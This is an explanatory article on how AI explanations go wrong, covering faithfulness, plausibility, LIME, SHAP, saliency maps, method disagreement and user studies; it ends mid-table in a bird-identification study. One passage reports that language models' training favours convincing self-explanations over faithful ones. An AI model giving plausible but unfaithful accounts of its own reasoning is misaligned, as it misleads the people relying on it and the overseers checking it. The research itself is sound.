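# Harms from erroneous AI explanations and how to evaluate explanation accuracy

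## What an AI explanation is and how its errors differ from prediction errors

An AI explanation is whatever an AI system shows a person as the reason for its output. A program that reads chest X-rays may suggest pneumonia and highlight part of the lung to show what it based the suggestion on. A lender's software may predict that a customer will default and list the factors that counted against them. These outputs are advice, and a doctor or loan officer still has to decide what to do with them. Developers add explanations to help people decide, but an explanation can go wrong in its own ways, even when the advice is right.

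AI programs have offered explanations since at least the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a significant explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). The name "explainable AI" (XAI) came decades later, from a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US military. By then the most accurate models had become too complex for anyone to read, and some laws called for information about the reasoning behind a decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as examples.

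### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each of a model's inputs by how much it contributed to the output. For example, a lender's model might give every customer 10 points of risk, add 40 for a short history at the current address, 5 for a missed payment and 5 for high debt, and predict default at 40 points or more. A customer with all three risk factors would score 60, and the feature attribution would be 40 for address history, 5 for the missed payment and 5 for debt. Anyone can read these contributions off a model this simple, but when a model has thousands of inputs that interact, software has to estimate them. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for doing so.

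A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It shows each pixel's share of the model's output as a heatmap over the picture. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and sometimes a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the model's output.

Other explanations show cases that resemble the present one. For example, a system might explain why it identified a bird as a cardinal by showing pictures of similar-looking cardinals. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) gave some participants example pictures like these in a task that involved identifying bird species.

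A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the lender would have accepted the customer if she had lived longer at her address, because her score would have been 20. Phillips and colleagues note that one decision can have many widely different counterfactuals. A system often shows just one of them. A counterfactual also need not reveal how the model works internally, which makes it attractive to companies that want to protect their intellectual property.

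Text is the most familiar form of explanation. The written explanations in the study by Kayser and colleagues linked a finding to its evidence in the scan, with details such as location, size and severity. Chatbots and other systems built on language models can also give reasons for their own answers, which researchers call self-explanations.

Explanations in all these forms also differ in where they come from. The lender's scoring table is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Anyone can work through it line by line for a customer and get the same 60 points. Decision trees and regression models are common examples. A post-hoc explanation comes from analyzing a model that was not built to be readable. The software that produces it often needs only to feed the model inputs and observe the outputs, without access to its internals. Martens and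 colleagues find some irony in addressing the complexity of one system by adding another. The added system can also be wrong about how the original model makes its decisions.

An interpretable model closes that gap, provided the lender shows people the actual table rather than a loose summary of it. Researchers disagree about whether lenders and hospitals must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Phillips and colleagues report that some authors assume such a trade-off, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases none exists.

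Written explanations do not fit clearly into either category. Kayser and colleagues call their model self-explaining because one network produces both the finding and the text. But the network predicts the finding first and then writes text to go with it, which it learned to do from sentences in radiologists' routine reports. The text may describe what drove the prediction, or it may only be the kind of sentence a radiologist tends to write beside that diagnosis, and the model's design does not establish which.

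### Prediction error, explanation error and plausibility

A model f takes information x about a case and gives advice f(x), and y is what turns out to be true. A prediction error is a mismatch between f(x) and y, as when the model predicts that a customer will default and the customer repays. The explanation, e, is a separate object. Comparing e with y makes little sense, but e can fail to match two other things.

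An explanation can be wrong about the model or about the facts. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or functional correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model to produce its output. Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Factual correctness is whether the explanation's claims about the case or subject are true, regardless of what the model used. An explanation that reports fluid at the base of the left lung is factually wrong if the lung is clear.

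An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a model has learned to recognise pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A heatmap that highlights the label is faithful because it shows what the model used, but it has no medical value. A text that describes a real shadow on the lung is factually correct but unfaithful, since the model relied on the label. Ward staff would prefer the text, but the heatmap would be far more useful to whoever decides whether the hospital should buy the software.

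Martens and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing two questions a rejected applicant might ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. A model can predict well without representing causes in the world, and it often relies on accurate proxies. For example, a short address history may correlate with default without causing it. The true answer to the first question can therefore be a poor answer to the second, and people who receive an explanation may easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

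The vocabulary of standards bodies allows the same confusion. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. The draft defines an explanation as the expression of either one in a form people can understand. Under that definition, a system could explain its decision by giving good reasons that played no part in it.

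Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, so it is a relation between e and its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it without regard to whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Researchers often measure it by checking how closely the words a model highlights match those marked by human annotators, or by asking people what they think of the explanation. Neither method examines the model itself. To most readers, a missed payment is a more plausible reason to refuse credit than a recent change of address, even if the model ignores payments.

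Some explanation methods are built in a way that favours plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards the generator for sounding like those people, but does not guarantee that its explanations describe the model. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends this concern to language models, arguing that their training favours convincing self-explanations over faithful ones. Plausible errors are dangerous because readers are less likely to check them.

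### NIST's explanation accuracy principle

NIST is the US government's measurement institute, so it comes to explanations as something one might hope to measure. Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that people intend or require to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
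- Explanation Accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system generated the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only with sufficient confidence in its output.

A system can satisfy the first two principles by giving a clear but false reason, and only Explanation Accuracy rules this out. The report distinguishes this principle from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate about how the system reached its conclusion, regardless of whether that conclusion is correct. In 2021, standard measures existed for decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing measures for explanation accuracy.

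NIST's principle requires faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must match the system's process. It doesn't require the reasons to make sense as medicine or credit policy. One of the report's own examples mixes up faithful reasons and sensible ones. In it, a face examiner receives information from an algorithm about which parts of two faces are useful for comparing them. According to the report, an accurate explanation can help the examiner and an inaccurate one could lead to a wrong decision. The claim about inaccurate explanations is fair, but the claim about accurate ones holds only if the algorithm relies on parts that distinguish faces. If it relies on the lighting, an accurate explanation will direct the examiner to the lighting, and will help only if the examiner learns from it to distrust the algorithm.

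The report also allows explanations to vary in detail. Phillips and colleagues consider it appropriate for a weather alert to give only "Tornado Warning" as its reason, because people have to act fast, even though this omits almost everything about why forecasters issued it. An omission is therefore not in itself an explanation error, but it can still deceive. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but deliberately withholds that she would also have been approved as a man. The explanation she receives may be entirely true of the model. Whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the reader needs the explanation for, which is one reason a single accuracy score is hard to define.

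NIST's later work has not filled the gap. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It uses transparency to cover what happened in a system, explainability to cover how the system made a decision, and interpretability to cover why. It refers readers to the 2021 report for more detail and provides no test of whether an explanation is accurate. NIST is revising the framework. Its research page on explainability, *AI Research* (2020), mentions plans for a "metrologist's guide to AI systems". NIST no longer maintains that page, which was last changed in March 2026 and lists no explainability report later than 2021.

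### A right prediction with a wrong reason

The customer with all three flags already has a loan and asks the lender to extend it. The lender refuses because her score is 60, and some months later she defaults on the existing loan. The prediction was right, but the refusal letter wrongly gives the missed payment as the reason. Removing the missed payment alone would lower her score only to 55, which is still a refusal, whereas removing the short address history alone would lower it to 20.

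Three yes-or-no flags give eight kinds of customer. The four with a long address history score 10, 15, 15 and 20, and the model predicts that all four will repay. The four with a short one score 50, 55, 55 and 60, and the model predicts that all four will default. The missed payment adds 5 points to the score but never changes the decision. An attribution of the score that lists it at 5 is therefore accurate, while a letter that gives it as the reason for the refusal is wrong. An explanation's accuracy can depend on whether it is an explanation of the score or of the decision.

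The customer is the obvious victim. She pays off the missed payment and reapplies, and the lender refuses her again with a score of 55. In the meantime she may move to a cheaper flat, and nobody has told her that this is about the worst thing she could do for her score.

A faulty explanation can also hurt the lender. Suppose a loan officer finds that the missed payment was a bank's clerical mistake, assumes it was the only reason for the refusal, and approves the loan. With the mistake corrected, the applicant's score is 55 and the model still predicts default. She does default, so the officer rejected a correct prediction because the explanation for it was faulty.

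The wrong explanation can also harm people who never see the letter. A customer with no missed payments who moved house last spring scores 50 and is refused credit. An auditor who reads letters like the first customer's will see missed payments given as the reason and conclude that the lender runs an ordinary credit policy, when it actually refuses everyone who has recently moved. A developer who responds to complaints by removing missed payments from the model will not change any decisions.

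How much harm a wrong reason did depends on what it is compared with. If the customer would otherwise have received the right reason, she lost the chance to do the one thing that would have changed the decision. If she would otherwise have received no reason, she lost what she spent on the missed payment, and perhaps also the push to call and ask. But if she would have guessed at the missed payment anyway, the wrong letter left her no worse off than no reason would have. An experiment that makes one of these comparisons does not answer the other. To learn whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, researchers need an advice-only condition, a group or round in which people see the advice without an explanation, as Kayser and colleagues included.

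An accurate explanation can still harm the lender. A customer who knows about the address rule can stay at the same address until the flag lapses, reapply with a score of 20 and get her extension, even though her debts and missed payment haven't changed. If she then defaults because of them, the lender is worse off for having told her the truth. The fault lies in the model, which puts nearly all its weight on a proxy. An accurate explanation exposes that weakness to the customer and to the lender's staff, who can correct it.

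### Right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation

Advice and explanation can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Suppose two customers both have all three flags and score 60, but one defaults and the other repays. The letter to each may give the true reason or the false one.

| | Explanation right: "short address history" | Explanation wrong: "missed payment" |
|---|---|---|
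| Advice right: the customer defaults | Customer and staff know what drove a correct prediction | The default seems to confirm the stated reason, and nobody looks further |
| Advice wrong: the customer repays | Staff can see that one weak fact carried the score, and may overrule it | The refusal looks well founded, and staff have less cause to question it |

The table classifies explanations by faithfulness, and its lower row, for wrong advice, would look different if the criterion were factual correctness. A faithful explanation of wrong advice tends to help, because it exposes the poor grounds for the advice. A factually correct explanation of wrong advice supports a false conclusion with true statements, which may well make the conclusion more persuasive. Kayser and colleagues, who judge explanations by factual correctness, therefore call wrong advice with a correct explanation "misleading"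 and wrong advice with a poor explanation "revealing". They call right advice "convincing" when the explanation is correct and "confusing" when it is poor. Factual correctness is also linked to whether the advice is right, while faithfulness has no such inherent link. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information, as one would expect when the explanation has to justify diagnosing a disease the patient does not have.

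Researchers usually measure what people do with the advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Morrison and colleagues combine these with right and wrong explanations in a four-way design, in which a person who follows correct advice that came with an incorrect explanation still counts as having relied on the AI correctly. That is reasonable for the decision at hand, but it means the letter about the missed payment could count as a success in such a study, since everyone who accepted the refusal decided correctly. The study would not measure the customer's wasted money or the auditor's false picture of the lender.

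### Why outcomes expose one kind of error and rarely the other

Prediction errors tend to be discovered because the actual outcome, y, becomes known. Once a customer repays or defaults, or a biopsy result comes back, someone can compare the outcome with f(x) without knowing how the model works. Some errors stay hidden, because a lender that rejects a new applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. But over enough cases a lender can work out how often the model is wrong, and the effects of an unusually bad model will appear in the lender's accounts.

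No comparable event reveals why a model produced a score of 60. The customer's default is equally consistent with the missed payment or the address having driven the prediction. Worse, people may read a run of correct predictions as support for the reasons given with them, though a model can predict accurately even if those reasons are false every time. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that explanations, unlike predictions, have no ground truth to check them against, and that in practice users receive explanations they cannot verify.

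The customer can test the letter's explanation by clearing the missed payment and applying again, but this is a poor test. By then months have passed, her debts have changed, the lender may have updated its model, and a second letter can always give a different reason. Most people will not try even once. A better test compares many decisions made at the same time. If missed payments were the real reason for refusal, customers with a short address history and no missed payments would get credit, but this model always refuses them. The explanation therefore lacks what the ISO/IEC draft calls "behavioural accuracy", the fit between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. The customer cannot check this because she has no access to other people's files or to the model.

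Factual errors are easier to catch, but readers have to look for them rather than wait for an outcome to reveal them. A radiologist who reads that there is fluid at the base of the left lung can check the scan. How well this works depends on the reader's expertise and time, and checking the facts does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

You can find the reasons behind a decision made with the lender's table by simple subtraction, but even researchers with full access to a large neural network have no list of reasons to compare with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem for language models. It explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and their conclusions can vary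 with the task and the model.

### What studies mean by an "incorrect" explanation

Published findings about "incorrect explanations" are hard to compare, because researchers use the phrase for different things.

In some experiments, an incorrect explanation is one that contradicts the predicted class or the material in front of the participant. Baer and colleagues describe the incorrect explanations in the bird study by Morrison and colleagues as logically inconsistent with what participants saw. An example would be a text that says a plain brown bird has a red crest. Baer and colleagues put two other experiments with text explanations in the same group, one on architectural styles and one on logic puzzles. The researchers made these errors on purpose, and a careful participant could in principle spot them.

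Kayser and colleagues use "incorrect" to mean clinically false. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was factually correct, using a seven-point scale. The paper explicitly distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness and plausibility. To assign the four labels, the researchers split explanations at the midpoint of the ratings, so an "incorrect" explanation is one from the lower half and may still contain much that is true. A heatmap that faithfully showed the model relying on the wrong part of the chest would presumably get a low rating, because the radiologists were rating whether explanations were clinically correct.

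Baer and colleagues call an explanation incorrect when its highlights are misplaced relative to a known rule. They simulated an AI that sorted time series, which are measurements plotted as a line over time, by a feature in a particular stretch of the line. Because they had written the rule, they knew which stretch mattered and could draw highlights that overlapped it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Their definition is the closest of these to faithfulness. However, it applies to an artificial classifier, and participants had no knowledge of the subject that might have helped them notice a mistake.

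Researchers also use the word "fidelity" in different ways. Phillips and colleagues treat it as closely related to explanation accuracy, while Baer and colleagues treat it as a synonym for correctness. Morrison and colleagues use it only for explanations that are partly right, and use "imperfect XAI" for the simple contrast between correct and incorrect ones. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in the final version of its specification, from September 2025, and gives "explainability" and "interpretability" as the main example.

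These differences limit what a study of one kind of error can show about another. An experiment in which clinically false sentences mislead doctors does not show that an unfaithful heatmap would do the same, because the heatmap may point at a sensible part of the lung. A study that checked explanations against the customer's file would count the letter about the missed payment as correct, because she did miss the payment. Only a comparison with the model would show that the lender refused her for another reason.

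## How explanation methods produce wrong explanations

A post-hoc method infers a model's reasons by comparing the case being explained with something else, such as slightly altered copies, an average customer or a black image. A different comparison can produce a different explanation of the same prediction, and the recipient rarely knows which comparison the software used. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all such methods rely on assumptions of this kind. Even a correct calculation can therefore become a wrong explanation if the reader misinterprets it.

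### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image or changing a customer's details at random.
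2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, usually with a limit on the number of features, and show its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME works perfectly on the lender's scoring table. Copies of the customer's record with some of her flags removed score between 10 and 60, and the linear fit recovers the flags' 40, 5 and 5 points. If LIME explains the decision instead of the score, it attributes the decision entirely to the address history, which is also correct. Problems arise with more complex models.

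Many of the altered copies LIME makes of an input are unrealistic, because it usually changes each feature without regard to the others. A copy may describe a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model learned nothing about such people, so its outputs for them can be close to arbitrary, but they still influence the explanation LIME fits. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes a cruder case in which the data has a separate yes-or-no column for every occupation, so LIME can produce people with two occupations or none.

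LIME's explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs x³ − x, and the case to explain is x = 0. If the weighted copies form a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation s, the fitted line has a slope of 3s² − 1. With s = 0.1 the slope is −0.97, so increasing x appears to lower the output. With s = 1 the slope is +2, so increasing x appears to raise it, and at about s = 0.58 x appears to have no effect. Each slope is correct for its neighbourhood. *Green LIME* (2025) calls it difficult or impossible to specify a reasonable width when the shape of the model's decision surface is unclear, and people mostly use LIME on such models.

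Because the copies are random, two runs can also give different explanations of the same case. According to *Green LIME*, this instability has become the most frequent criticism of LIME, although Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the method, described it as fairly robust to sampling noise. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. Patel measured the effect on a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME's explanations of the same 120 people varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. Patel did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation, so these ratios apply only to the settings used in that test.

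Random variation is the easiest of these problems to fix, since using more copies reduces it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys dozens of variants, including one that estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs and others that sample from a learned model of realistic data. But using more copies doesn't determine the right width, s. Even with a million copies, the estimated slope for x³ − x would still be −0.97 or +2, depending on s.

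Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. They also noted that a model may be highly non-linear even near the case being explained, and suggested measuring how well the line fits the copies and telling the user. This is worth doing, but a good fit is only weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. In Patel's experiment the quality of the fit stayed almost constant while the attributions changed, and a line can fit unrealistic copies very well.

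### SHAP

SHAP adapts a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features in the full set F. Feature i then receives

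φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. So φᵢ is the average change in expected output from adding feature i, taken over all orderings. The values add up to the output minus the average output, a property called completeness.

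SHAP gives common features little credit because it measures distance from the average. Suppose nine in ten of the lender's applicants have a short address history, one in ten has a missed payment, and the flags occur independently. For the customer with all three flags, SHAP gives the address history 40 × (1 − 0.9) = 4 points and the missed payment 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5 points. The calculation is correct, since the missed payment moves her score further from the average. But a lender that puts the top SHAP feature in its refusal letters will tell her about the missed payment, which never changes a decision. SHAP would give 0.1 to the address history and nothing to the missed payment if it were applied to the decision instead of the score.

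The format of the data can also change SHAP values. Patel grouped ages into bands before they reached the model, and KernelSHAP's value for age shifted by more than its random noise under all six groupings. For 45 to 94 per cent of people, the shift was large even though the predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of features barely changed, so someone who read only the top three would not have noticed the shift. Grouping ages also changes the model's input, so part of the shift may be a faithful response to that change.

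### Correlated features and two versions of SHAP

The formula doesn't specify what it means to know only some of the features. The conditional version averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the rest at random from the whole dataset, even if the resulting combination could never occur. The two versions give the same result when features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but then assume independence to make the calculation manageable, so in practice SHAP computes the interventional version.

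Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a tiny model, f(x) = x₁. It has a second input, x₂, which it ignores. In the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the case (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
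| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each comes first in half of the orderings. In the conditional version, whichever comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets 0.25. In the interventional version, x₁ adds 0.5 in either position and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

The conditional values measure how much each feature reveals about the output, and x₂ reveals everything because it is a copy of x₁. The interventional values measure how the output changes when someone changes one input and keeps the other fixed.

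Both versions of Shapley values can mislead. Suppose x₁ is whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x₂ is whether she belongs to an ethnic minority, and the two always coincide. A developer who sees a value of 0.25 for ethnicity may delete it from the model and find that every decision stays the same. An auditor who sees 0 may conclude that the refusals have nothing to do with ethnicity, although the lender refuses exactly the people it would refuse if it used ethnicity directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the dispute over the two versions to redlining, the practice of denying services by neighbourhood, and finds serious problems with both.

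Like LIME, the interventional version also has the weakness of running the model on unrealistic inputs. To calculate its value for x₂ alone, it has to use the combination (0, 1), which no real person has. A second model, f(x) = x₂, makes the same decision as the first for every real applicant, but the interventional version gives 0.5 to ethnicity and 0 to the district. The two explanations differ only because the models differ on people who do not exist. The effect is weaker but still present when the correlation is less extreme. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that the method uses for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the model's training data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that trained models which agree on their predictions can also receive different SHAP values.

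Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one because a model's inputs cause its output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans and let each simulated applicant move their top-ranked features to the average value, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. They also trained a model to predict mortality without giving it people's body mass index. The conditional version still assigned importance to body mass index, because body mass index correlates with features that the model does use.

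These results favour the interventional version for a customer who wants to know why this lender refused her. They do not show that acting on its explanation would make her more likely to repay, because the loan test measured only changes in the model's prediction.

### Gradient saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. A bright pixel on a gradient saliency map means that a slight change to that pixel would noticeably affect the output.

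A gradient saliency map shows how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so it can miss pixels that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and has raised the output to 1. The same can happen with an X-ray. Once a shadow on the lung has raised the model's pneumonia score to its maximum, making the shadow slightly lighter doesn't change the score, so the map may leave the shadow blank. A doctor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had not used the shadow.

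This flattening, called saturation, is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), researchers gradually brightened pictures from black to normal and ran them through Inception, an image classifier from Google. For most pictures, saturation had set in by a fifth of normal brightness.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

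IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. But someone has to choose the baseline, and for images it is often a black picture, which makes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) zero for every black pixel. A collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as an unusually dark area, so a map with a black baseline would show little there, however heavily the model relied on that area. Some saliency methods have a more basic fault, which is that their maps change little even when researchers randomise the model's weights.

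### Disagreement between methods

These methods make different comparisons, so they often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial. Interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but mostly ignored the exact numbers because different methods use different units.

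The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal risk scores, credit records, news articles and photographs. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the criminal risk data, 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Random variation is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement, because they generally used enough samples for each method's results to settle.

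On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement between two explanations does not prove that either is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with the baseline (0, 0) and the case (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone from 0 would not change the output. The paper calls a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that choosing between methods usually means choosing between sets of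 assumptions, so papers should state which assumptions they used. That would help a researcher, but a customer given two conflicting reasons for her refusal still wouldn't know which one to act on.

Practitioners often choose between conflicting explanations on poor grounds. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations that disagreed, and about a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one were that it matched their intuition. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations but doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model. The paper also reports that 86 per cent of responses about handling such conflicts in everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution, but only 14 people answered that question.

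*XALIGN* (2026) recommends that when explanation methods disagree, analysts investigate before acting on the prediction. It also treats agreement as an indicator of robustness, but methods can agree because they share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both run the model on unrealistic inputs. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

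Better methods may not prevent wrong explanations, because mathematicians have proved limits on what some kinds of method can do. The best-known result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

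The theorem concerns people who use an attribution to predict what happens when a feature changes. When a model has only one feature, completeness alone is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a model uses only income to predict that a customer has a 60 per cent risk of default, and its average prediction is 40 per cent. Completeness requires income to receive the 20-point difference, whether earning slightly more would raise her predicted risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

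Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with many features. For any model behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model has both. A person who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when judging whether a change would help the customer, or whether the model is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray. The proof requires that the baseline data extend beyond the neighbourhood of the case, and that the class of possible models be able to vary freely outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

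This is a worst-case result and might not apply to the models people train in practice. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where common methods recover the behaviour exactly, or to gradients used as a guide to tiny changes. It also does not make SHAP values wrong as a description of how far each feature moved the output from the average. Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but the theorem is about methods that have both.

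A computer-checked result shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, and that retraining a lender's model with a different random seed can reverse which of them it relies on more. A ranking that follows each model can then flip when the lender retrains, a ranking that stays fixed will be wrong about some of the models, and one that declares a tie is incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed this kind of instability.

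Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution fails even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter for default. It suits a refusal letter less well, because one model refused the customer, and the average may not describe that model.

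Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that checking a model for sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs if the check is to catch over 90 per cent of sensitive models without false alarms, even when the output cannot change too abruptly. Some questions need far fewer runs. The lender can learn whether clearing the missed payment would get the customer her loan by running its model once more with that flag removed.

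## Wrong explanations attached to correct advice

When an AI's advice is right, anyone who follows it decides correctly, even if the explanation is wrong. The explanation can still do harm in two ways. It can lead people to reject the advice, or people may follow the advice, believe the explanation, and make mistakes later as a result. Researchers have looked for both kinds of harm, mostly in tasks such as naming birds or buildings, where they can make sure the advice is right.

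Many of these studies compare wrong explanations with right ones. The difference in people's accuracy has two parts:

right − wrong = (right − none) + (none − wrong)

The difference between the effects of right and wrong explanations combines how much a right explanation helps, compared with advice alone, and how much a wrong one hurts. If right explanations help a lot, a study can find a large difference even when wrong ones do no harm. Some of the studies have no advice-only condition, so they cannot separate the two effects.

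### Birds

Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to name the species of bird in twelve photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI's answer and its explanation could each be right or wrong, and each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations. A short test at the start divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

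About half the participants read text explanations, and the rest saw three photographs of similar birds. The researchers called a text wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. For example, one text for a cerulean warbler described a grey head, which the species doesn't have. They called a set of photographs wrong if at least two of the three showed a species other than the one the AI had named. The researchers selected these explanations from errors the software had actually made.

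The study measured responses to correct advice by counting how often people who first misidentified a bird switched to the AI's correct answer. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance were the only cause.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, photographs | 91% | 65% | .01 |
| Experts, photographs | 56% | 40% | .10 |
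| Non-experts, text | 89% | 86% | .68 |
| Experts, text | 43% | 50% | not given |

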